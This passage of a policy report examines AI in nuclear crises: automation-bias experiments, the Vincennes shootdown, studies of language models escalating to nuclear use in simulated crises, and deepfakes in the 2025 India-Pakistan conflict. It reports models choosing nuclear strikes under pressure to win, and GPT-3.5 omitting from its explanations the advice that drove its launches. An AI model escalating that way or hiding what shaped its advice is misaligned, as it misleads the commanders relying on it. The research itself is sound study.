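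This is the most direct evidence that a trusted machine can lead people towards nuclear use, but it is limited. Going by the percentages, about 11 people launched in the group with the trusted AI and three or four in each of the other groups, so the result would have changed noticeably if a few people had decided differently. About two-thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and only 7% knew much about nuclear security. The finding also comes from a single test scenario.

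Tao also points out that no group received the same advice from a human. A human analyst who had been right four times might have swayed just as many people. If so, the experiment measured deference to trusted advisers in general, and removing the AI would not solve the problem.

The effect in a real crisis could be smaller or larger. Leaders may think harder when millions of lives are at stake, and may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would be under far more stress, and a real system might analyse thousands of indicators that no one could read in time. Officers might also have worked with the system for years without seeing a serious mistake, whereas Tao's participants had seen theirs work only four times.

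### Do officers defer to machines?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared machine advice with human advice in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or was still in training.

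Participants changed their answers most often after advice from a well-trained human. When the adviser was still in training, they changed their answers more often for an AI than for a human. People therefore do not simply rank machines above humans, although they seem more willing to trust a partly trained AI than a partly trained human.

Knowledge of AI mattered too, but trust did not rise or fall steadily with it. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. They interpret the rise as overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to see its limits. The pattern is plausible, but the figure for the most knowledgeable comes from the end of a fitted curve, where there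 were few people. It also counts changes after right and wrong advice together, so a low figure could reflect good judgement or stubbornness.

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

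| Response to AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of wrong-advice trials (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row allows for differences in age, sex, skill at the task and views of AI.

The rejection figures probably exaggerate algorithm aversion. The number of trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so Kahn and colleagues appear to have included rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. A participant who was correct from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine.

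The same way of counting would also make automation bias look rarer than it is, because people who were already wrong had no right answer to abandon. But it doesn't easily explain why cadets did better. They were more accurate in the practice rounds, so they probably started with more right answers, yet they abandoned fewer of them.

The cadets followed wrong advice in fewer than one in ten of the trials where it appeared. If officers simply deferred to machines, the cadets should have followed it most of the time. They were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser, human or AI, was well tested, so they were responding to evidence of quality. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, by contrast, calls automation bias a well-documented tendency of human operators to defer to machine recommendations.

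Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the difference, but do not claim to have proved it. West Point selects its students, and the cadets who took part were volunteers. The public survey also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

### From aircraft to missiles

Good judgement is easier when identifying aircraft than in nuclear warning. The cadets could compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide, but an officer who receives an AI assessment of a rival's intentions has no such guide. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because every participant who could change an answer had first received advice.

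The order of events also matters. In the aircraft task, people committed to an answer before they saw the recommendation, whereas Tao's participants saw the AI's assessment together with the data before deciding. This may be one reason the trusted AI had such a large effect there. In a warning centre, the software's classification might well be the first thing an officer sees.

Cadets are also years away from the posts in which they might advise on nuclear use. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior officers, who were studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated their trust in nine imaginary military uses of AI, which varied at random in features such as precision, human oversight and civilian deaths. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 when humans and machines shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully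 autonomous. It was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.47 for those that caused the most civilian deaths. Trust did not depend on whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology.

Lushenko takes this as evidence that soldiers do not defer uncritically to machines. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But the officers were describing their attitudes in a calm setting, and people who say they want human oversight may still accept a machine's answer when they are tired and short of time. The scenarios also described new military technology used in a large war for tasks such as strikes and intelligence collection, not for advising a leader about a possible nuclear attack.

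Research outside the military suggests that people are more careful with AI when they are doing their own jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined why some studies find automation bias and others do not. Many studies that found it had paid online workers to judge matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own work, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent. The studies differed in other ways too, so expertise may not be the whole explanation. But AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* reports that, in tests of human-AI teams, experts often struggled to recognise and recover from AI mistakes.

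Nuclear officers have a strong reason to be careful, but they lack much of the practice and feedback that make people expert in other fields. A doctor sees many patients and often learns whether a diagnosis was right, while no serving officer has ever seen a real nuclear attack on a warning screen.

### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf with about 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner but the crew rejected its answer. The Stanley Center draws the opposite lesson, saying that Aegis misidentified the plane as a fighter and the crew trusted it too much.

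The official inquiry fits neither account fully. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, which remained a human task. But its sensor data were accurate and showed the plane climbing. One operator reported several times that it was descending towards the ship. The officer in charge of air defence passed this on to the captain without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown that the plane was climbing.

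The crew therefore rejected a correct machine reading, or failed to take it in, but there is little sign that they distrusted the machine. The ship was in a gunfight with Iranian boats and had received warnings of a possible attack that weekend. A stray identification signal had already led an operator to label the plane an F-14 fighter. Medical experts who advised the inquiry suggested that people under such stress may reject data that conflict with what they expect. The general who reviewed the inquiry's findings thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive.

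According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy historian's account, the Aegis computer system added to the confusion by reassigning the plane's track number to an American jet far away. When the captain used that number to ask about the plane, he received an accurate answer about the jet, which was descending.

Cox also describes the opposite mistake. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had correctly judged the plane to be an airliner, but he did not tell the *Vincennes* because he assumed that its more advanced radar gave a better picture. He deferred to that machine without seeing its data, which was accurate but which the *Vincennes* crew overlooked in the same few minutes.

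### When several sources repeat one mistake

Three other members of the *Vincennes* crew supported the report that the plane was descending, but the inquiry could not tell whether they had reached that view independently. False confirmation occurs when several sources repeat the same error and the listener counts each as separate evidence. AI tools could easily cause this, because products with different names may run on the same model, learn from the same data or use one another's output.

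A small amount of shared error can remove most of the value of a second opinion. In the earlier base-rate example, an alarm raised by both of two independent warning systems was about 50% likely to be real. If the second system repeats one in ten of the first system's false alarms, that figure falls to about 1%. A leader who wrongly assumed the systems were independent would overestimate the chance of a real attack about fiftyfold.

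A second experiment in Tao's thesis shows how one model's error could spread to another. Tao gave the crisis scenarios to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as if they were human participants. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the final crisis. With advice from the trusted AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four of ten. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanation did not mention the advice and presented the warning data as alarming. Anyone who read those explanations would have thought that a second system had independently examined the evidence and found an attack likely.

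Both models are old, and ten runs are too few to estimate how often this would happen today. But the same problem arises whenever one tool reads another's conclusions without reporting that it did. Like Higgins, Tao recommends training such tools on different data, and adds that none should receive another's output.

If three advisers have all read the same AI-written summary, their agreement is little extra evidence that the summary is right. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI used across military systems, including some with no formal nuclear role, may create "false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders. To guard against this, a leader's staff would have to record the source of each assessment and the tools used to prepare it.

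### What reduces these errors

Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which forming their own view before seeing a machine's advice led people to use AI more appropriately and make more accurate decisions. A warning centre could have one analyst assess the raw data before seeing the software's assessment, while a colleague works with the software as usual. This would take little time, and if the two analysts disagreed, the commander would know that something needed checking.

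Better displays would also help. The large screens on the *Vincennes* could not show a plane's altitude as it changed, so officers had to rely on spoken reports or look down at small consoles. Crowe recommended considering a display that showed whether a plane was climbing or descending. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports, especially those that arrived just before the captain had to decide whether to fire.

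Human supervision does little good if the supervisors do not understand the machine. After the Patriot accidents of 2003, the US Army psychologist John Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, according to Breaking Defense.

The most promising remedy is training in which people see the system fail. In Tao's experiment, one failure brought the launch rate back to that of the group with no AI. Such training is cheap, and a military could give it to everyone who handles warnings, including the leader who would decide whether to launch.

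The experiment leaves some doubt about how well this would work in practice. Only minutes before the test, participants had seen a very similar failure, in which the AI gave an alarming assessment of a quiet situation. They might not have recognised a different kind of error, or remembered the lesson a year later. Because trusting the AI was the mistake in the test scenario, the result cannot show whether the same people would have dismissed a correct warning. Exercises should therefore include several kinds of failure, along with true warnings that look doubtful at first, so that officers learn to check the system rather than simply ignore it.

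Even good exercises may not prepare people for the stress of a real crisis. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reports that the *Vincennes* crew had trained with Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat, but had never experienced the psychological pressure of battle. Militaries can make exercises more stressful. They would also need to repeat them, because the longer the system works correctly, the more reason officers have to stop checking it.

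## What language models recommend in simulated nuclear crises

Participants in Tao's experiment read advice that Tao had written in advance. Other researchers have tested what real systems would advise by giving large language models, the text-producing AI behind chatbots, invented crises and recording their choices. The results range from almost no nuclear use to a launch every time, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers set up the crisis.

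### How model output reaches a leader

Military staff may use a language model to summarise intelligence, combine data from many sensors, draft options or simulate a possible war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives the example of an officer at US European Command who enters data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The commander would receive a list of options that several people may have edited. The commander might not know that a model wrote the first draft, and would not see the options it left out.

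Some military planning software already uses language models. *WARBENCH* (2026) describes COA-GPT, which uses a version of GPT-4 to draft courses of action. According to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), companies are building, testing or selling language-model tools that combine battlefield data and help manage the fighting.

In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, its own generative AI platform. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites it as one sign that language models have entered defence work. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that most parts of the US military came to use Anthropic's model Claude every day, together with Maven, a Pentagon system that identifies possible targets in drone footage. During the 2026 war with Iran, military sources told the Washington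 Post that AI was turning weeks of battle planning into real-time operations.

None of these reports describes a model advising on nuclear weapons, but a crisis with a nuclear-armed state would probably involve the same planners and tools. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now promised human control. Those promises do not rule out the use of these tools in such a crisis.

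### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other models and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had the better nuclear arsenal and the other a much larger army. The scenarios ranged from a test of alliances to the fear of an imminent first strike.

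On every turn, each model went through four steps:

1. It assessed the situation, the rival's credibility and its own ability to forecast.
2. It predicted the rival's next action.
3. It chose a signal, which was a public statement of what it intended to do.
4. It chose an action, which could differ from the signal.

Each model chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, before seeing the other's choice. The side that took the more forceful action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Actions at nuclear levels also had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

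The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level or went beyond it.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear strike | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two wars happened by accident, after GPT-5.2 ordered several limited strikes in one game and issued a final warning in another, and accidents turned both actions into all-out attacks.

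GPT-5.2 reached the level of a nuclear strike more often, and won more often, when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it reached that level 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level every time and won six of eight. A model that looks cautious in one test may therefore be aggressive in another.

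The deadline may not be the whole reason. The scenarios with deadlines also contained more alarming instructions than the others. One told the players that success required "decisive nuclear action", and another said that defeat would destroy their government. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. But he also reports that GPT-5.2 backed away in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, so the deadline probably had some effect of its own.

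Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but the models chose none of them in more than 600 decisions. The mildest action they chose was returning all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they did 6.9% of the time. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

Payne finds the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The game's setup partly explains it. A player who conceded would normally lose territory, and in several scenarios players were told that backing down would drive away allies or invite further challenges. In a real crisis, a small concession can end the danger for both sides, as in 1962, when the United States privately agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey. Payne's game had no way to reward such a deal.

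### What the 95% figure counts

News coverage of Payne's study used the 95% figure for different things. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied it to signalling, or threats, in the headline and to nuclear strikes in a quotation from Payne. Computer Weekly first reported strikes in 95% of games, then used the figure for signalling. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported at least one nuclear detonation in 20 of the 21 games.

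The paper reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one for a limited strike rather than the destruction of cities, also in 95% of games. In the one game without tactical nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played against itself, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

Even the second figure may slightly overstate how often a weapon went off. Payne counts every action at or above the level of a limited strike, including two higher levels that are threats against cities rather than attacks. The count also seems to include accidents, since Payne attributes two all-out wars to GPT-5.2 that it did not choose.

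### 380,000 answers to separate questions

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a much simpler test. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 were about escalation, and the rest were about arms control, whether to acquire nuclear weapons and how to stop another state from acquiring them. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

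In the escalation scenarios, each model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. It faced no opponent and could not win or lose. Every model chose to use nuclear force in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Each model chose to threaten nuclear force more often, in 8% to 22% of its answers.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the same answer five times on just 25% of prompts, compared with 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Although Gemini's answers were more consistent, it recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

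Two officers could put the same question to the same model and bring their commander opposite recommendations. An officer who asks only once can't see that the next answer might be different. Asking several times would reveal the problem with little effort, but only if staff know to do it. The experiments used a setting that allows a fair amount of randomness, so a stricter setting would probably make the answers more consistent without improving them.

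Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. These differences may reflect the countries' circumstances rather than prejudice. North Korea and Pakistan have weaker conventional forces than their main rivals, and Pakistan's strategy relies on the threat of early nuclear use. In a small sample of answers examined closely, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Still, the tendency to recommend nuclear threats for North Korea could mislead an American analyst who uses a model to predict what that country will do.

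Gemini recommended no escalation in a crisis more often than any other model, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control in 69% of answers. The arms control questions offered only two options, cooperating or refusing. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, models picked it 14 times out of 24 and each time proposed cooperating with conditions. Some of the apparent opposition to arms control therefore came from the lack of a middle option.

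### Why the results differ so much

Part of the gap between Payne's 95% and the benchmark's 2% arises because Payne counted games, each of which contained about 31 choices on average. If a model chose nuclear use in 2% of decisions, and each decision were independent, it would do so at least once in about 47% of games of that length. A rate of 9% per decision would produce Payne's 95%. Decisions in a game are not independent, but the calculation shows how a fairly low rate per decision can make nuclear use likely at some point in a long crisis.

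The rest of the gap comes mainly from the goal the models were given. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision in a contest over a scarce resource, so there was no long crisis in which to escalate. The prompt included the statement that the leadership expected to "WIN". Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and launching them brought immediate victory without retaliation. All three studies tested GPT-5.2, so its results are useful for comparison.

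| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Choose one move in a game it should win, against an enemy that cannot retaliate | 100% of runs in English |
| Payne | Play a whole crisis against another nuclear power | 64% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options, with no winner | Under 2% of answers |

A model's nuclear use in one test is therefore weak evidence of what it would recommend in another. The consequences of choosing an option matter more than which options are available. Payne's models were as free to choose peace as those in the benchmark, but they would have lost ground by doing so. Alarming language alone had a small effect. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike, GPT-5.2's rate of choosing nuclear options rose by only about four percentage points.

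Some models were less likely to launch when they didn't need to. In Touchent's test, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of English runs when it would otherwise lose, but never when the sides were level or it was winning. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs even when it was winning comfortably.

Small changes in wording could also matter a lot. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet to write out its analysis in English, which it would presumably have done anyway, its launch rate in the winning position rose from 40% to 93%. When the instruction asked for Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. Touchent emphasises the gap between 93% and 37%, and suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on the victims. The rise from 40% to 93% is at least as striking, since the English instruction seems harmless and 37% is close to the original rate. When the whole prompt was in Japanese,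 with no instruction about language, Claude Sonnet never launched from the winning position.

### Earlier experiments

Before language models existed, the US military tried replacing human wargame players with computer models, and play became more "rational" and nuclear use more frequent, according to research cited in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024).

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran the first widely cited test of language models in simulated crises. In each run, one model controlled eight invented nations, which interacted over 14 simulated days and could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. All five models tested showed some escalation, often suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4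 that lacked the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. Ordinary users would not encounter this version. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 newer models.

To compare language models with people, Lamparth and colleagues asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise the US president during a fictional clash with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same exercise, which offered no nuclear options. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine.

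The results of this experiment were mixed, although Payne cites it as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than experts. The models were more likely than the experts to tell American forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon select targets automatically. GPT-3.5 was the most confrontational of the three models even though it matched the experts on the most actions, so the number of matches is a poor measure of how dangerous a model's advice would be.

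According to Jensen and colleagues, Shrivastava and colleagues had already found in 2024, before the benchmark, that models changed their decisions in a simulated military crisis when researchers reworded the prompt or ran it again. Those models gave free-form answers, so the instability is not just a product of multiple-choice questions.

A more recent comparison with people gives a milder picture of newer models. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same briefings and options as university students in four simulated crises, including one about Taiwan and one about Greenland and the Arctic. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation. They picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second.

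The second-round figures are close to what random choice would produce, since each question had three to six options. Like the students, the models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. A model can describe a harsh measure in cooperative language, so its explanations are weaker evidence of restraint than its choices.

### Can users simply ask for restraint?

Elbaum and Panter think these findings have caused too much alarm. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' simulation with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tried changes any user could make. When they added fewer than 50 words asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate, its average escalation score fell by 57%, and nuclear attacks no longer occurred in any of the ten runs. Nearly eliminating the randomness in its answers cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national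 security are premature.

The experiment shows that a model's tendency to escalate can be changed. But it used one small model and one starting situation, and its scoring did not record whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model that always recommended surrender would have scored very well. If a sentence about de-escalation can make a model more cautious, an order to win can also make it less cautious, and an officer under pressure may write such an order without realizing it has that effect.

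### From the test to a real crisis

The games' results matter even though the games reward winning. In Payne's, models that held back lost territory and faced no penalty for civilian deaths, so escalating was often good play. But models behaved very differently under the same rules: Claude playing itself reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, whereas GPT-5.2 playing itself never did. Rivera and colleagues did not tell their models that they were in a simulation, and those models still escalated. Real commanders also want to win, and may ask a model how to do it.

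A stronger reason for doubt is that militaries would use models differently from these researchers. They would add their own instructions, secret documents and other software, which could make the advice better or worse. Some models might refuse to help. Touchent presented the crisis as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, declined to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The tests therefore cannot predict how often a particular military system would recommend a nuclear strike, but they give its buyers a reason to test the exact version they plan to use, as Jensen and colleagues recommend, and to try several wordings of each question.

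The results are harder to interpret because the scenarios have no correct answers. A nuclear threat may sometimes be the least bad option, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' choices. Their data can't show whether threatening nuclear force in 8% of cases is too often, or whether experts would have done so in 20%. Inconsistency is easier to judge. If a model recommends restraint in one run of a scenario and a nuclear threat in the next, either one answer is poor advice or the choice is so close that the officer should know it is.

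None of these studies shows a model's advice changing an expert's decision, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. In most of them, the models' choices affected only other models or a score. Tao's experiment measured the effect on people, but most were not experts. Experts might reject a reckless recommendation at once but find it harder to notice a gradual effect, such as a nuclear threat that appears in every list of options until it seems routine. Jensen and colleagues worry about this kind of normalisation, but nobody has yet measured it.

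### Simulations as a planning tool

Payne argues that simulations like his could help planners, and he does not conclude that militaries should keep language models away from nuclear crises. He reasons that models can play thousands of games in situations with few or no historical examples, so planners could use them to look for weaknesses in an alliance or to see how an accident might spread. Elbaum and Panter also see wargaming as a good use for language models, since human players are expensive and can play only a few games.

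In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 held back for most of 18 turns while issuing warnings it did not carry out. Gemini concluded that the latest nuclear warning was a bluff, just before GPT-5.2 ordered the strikes that an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had read its opponent's record correctly, but the record came from earlier turns, when GPT-5.2 still had time to wait. A planner might learn from this game that human leaders could make the same mistake when an ultimatum is about to expire.

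Such a game can reveal how a crisis might go wrong, but not how likely that is. Payne says models are useful for this only if researchers know where the models reason like people and where they don't. Lamparth and colleagues found an important mismatch when they told the models to simulate discussions among advisers. The simulated advisers agreed with one another in what the researchers called "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change their decisions.

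## Fabricated media in confrontations between nuclear-armed states

Leaders in a nuclear crisis may see fabricated media on television or on their phones. A fake can lead to a bad decision if a leader or adviser believes it, or if the public believes it and presses leaders for a harsher response. Even a fake that nobody believes can give people a reason to doubt true evidence, which adds to the "liar's dividend", a term that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) dates to 2018.

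| What happens | What has to go wrong | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A leader or adviser believes a fake | It arrives at a tense moment and nobody checks it before the leader acts | Satellites, radar, intelligence staff, a call to the other side |
| The public believes a fake | It outruns the corrections, and leaders give in to the anger it causes | Fact-checkers, official statements, leaders who know the facts |
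| Someone dismisses a true report as fake | The report is unwelcome or hard to authenticate | Secure channels, independent confirmation |

### A fake on the president's phone

Dumbacher (2025) argues in the *Foreign Affairs* article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* that a deepfake could mislead an American president for a few minutes, which might be long enough to lead to a nuclear launch, since the president has sole authority to order one and little time to decide.

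Dumbacher describes two ways a fake could reach top decision-makers. The first is through their staff. When the warning system reports a threat, officials check it against secret sources and unclassified ones, including foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news. Military officers, civil servants and political appointees then decide what to report upwards and how to present it, and any of them might include something false. A fake could also reach the president or his close advisers directly. President Trump looks at deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them, as do many of his close advisers, and Dumbacher suspects that policymakers may trust their own eyes and devices more than an intelligence assessment.

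In Dumbacher's examples, a deepfake leads an American leader to mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on an American ally. In both cases the military activity is real, and the deepfake only changes how the leader interprets it. This is more plausible than a leader being fooled by a video of an entirely fictional missile attack, since satellites and radar would show no missiles.

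A fake could also mislead a leader before any alarm. As the earlier base-rate calculation showed, a leader who greatly overestimates the chance of war will treat an alarm that is probably false as a real attack. A fabricated speech or massacre could cause that overestimate days earlier, and the leader might still believe the fake when the alarm came.

The argument depends on several things going wrong at nearly the same time, and Dumbacher's real examples are less alarming than the imagined ones. In March 2022 a deepfake showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. Brookings' *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023) reports that Zelensky's office disowned the video immediately and had warned of such a video before the war. Dumbacher also acknowledges that a president does not have to launch on warning.

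Trump has since described checking such a report himself. During the 2026 war with Iran, social media posts claimed to show the American aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* on fire. Trump said the ship looked as if it was "burning down", so he called a general, who told him that nobody had fired at it (Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* (2026)). One phone call was enough because the ship was American and the general could easily find out what had happened. Trump also did not have to decide on a nuclear launch within ten minutes. If the video had shown a burning Chinese ship or a massacre in a foreign city, his staff might have needed hours to check it.

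### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it said were nine terrorist sites, and the two countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. The confrontation was their sixth militarised crisis since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, according to the Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (2026).

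False stories reached millions of people within days. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) describe these stories in detail. The table lists some of their examples, with the number of views on X for the most-viewed post of each.

| Claim | What people were shown | Views | Source |
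|---|---|---|---|
| Indian strikes ruined Rawalpindi's stadium | AI-generated image | 9.6 million | Khan and colleagues |
| India's navy destroyed Karachi's port | Footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia | 2.9 million | ISD |
| Pakistan was about to give India a "befitting reply" | Montage with a clip from the video game Arma III, posted by a Pakistani government account | 2.4 million | ISD |
| Pakistani jets were shot down over Bhuj in India | Flight simulator clip | 2.2 million | Khan and colleagues |
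| Pakistan's military spokesman admitted the loss of two jets | AI-altered video from 2024 | 0.8 million | ISD |

Only a minority of the fakes involved AI. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM published 101 fact-checks in May 2025, 69 of them about the conflict. BOOM's *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo* (2025) reports that 64.4% of the 101 dealt with old or unrelated material and 13 involved AI. Even if all 13 were about the conflict, they would make up about 19% of the conflict fact-checks. Khan and colleagues also found that recycled footage was the most common technique on both sides.

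These are shares of the items fact-checkers chose to examine, and they don't account for how many people saw each one. The stadium image had more than three times as many views as any other post in the table, so AI may have made up a larger share of what people saw than of the fakes themselves.

The spokesman video was much better made than most of the others. Nighat Dad, the founder of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, said that its lip movements were nearly perfect and that only the dialect and some mispronounced Urdu words gave it away. The video reached mainstream news debates before anyone debunked it, according to RNZ (2025).

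But the false story about Karachi's port spread just as well without AI. At least ten Indian news channels reported an attack on the port based on social media posts. Kiren Rijiju, an Indian government minister, shared the story with a photograph of a 2023 naval drill. On 9 May, a post on the port's own account reported heavy damage from an Indian strike, which the port later blamed on a hacker. Anyone who checked the story at that point would have found it supported by news channels, a minister and the port's own account.

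Platforms corrected little of this in time. Of 437 posts on X that Khan and colleagues examined, only 73 carried a Community Note, a correction written by other users. The conflict lasted four days, and the note on the Pakistani government's video-game clip took more than 20 hours to appear.

A later study, *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, Digital Rights Foundation, 2026), compared how false stories travelled on several platforms. It attributes much of their spread to a shortage of reliable information at an emotional moment and to recommender systems that favour engaging posts. Neither condition depends on AI-generated video, although AI makes it cheaper to supply what a frightened audience wants to see.

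### Whether the fakes reached the people in charge

*Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that AI-enabled disinformation could easily have turned the crisis into a long conflict, possibly with a direct nuclear confrontation. SIPRI warned in 2025 that strikes on nuclear-related military sites, combined with disinformation from third parties, "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis" (quoted in ThePrint, *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis*).

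Wan does not identify any official decision that fabricated media changed. His most concrete evidence is a statement by General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, that Indian forces spent 15% of their time countering fake news. This diverted officers from watching the enemy, but it also suggests that they recognised the rumours as false. Khan, Raj and Khan write that online falsehoods contributed to real-world escalation, but they document posts and broadcasts, not government decisions.

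The evidence that nuclear danger was low is also inconclusive. India's army chief said that nuclear matters did not arise in the military talks, but he had a reason to make the crisis sound controlled, and a government considering its nuclear options would be unlikely to discuss them with its enemy. According to Newswav's *India, Pakistan developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems*, SIPRI judged in its 2026 assessment that both sides took deliberate steps to keep the conflict conventional, although the risk of rapid escalation remained.

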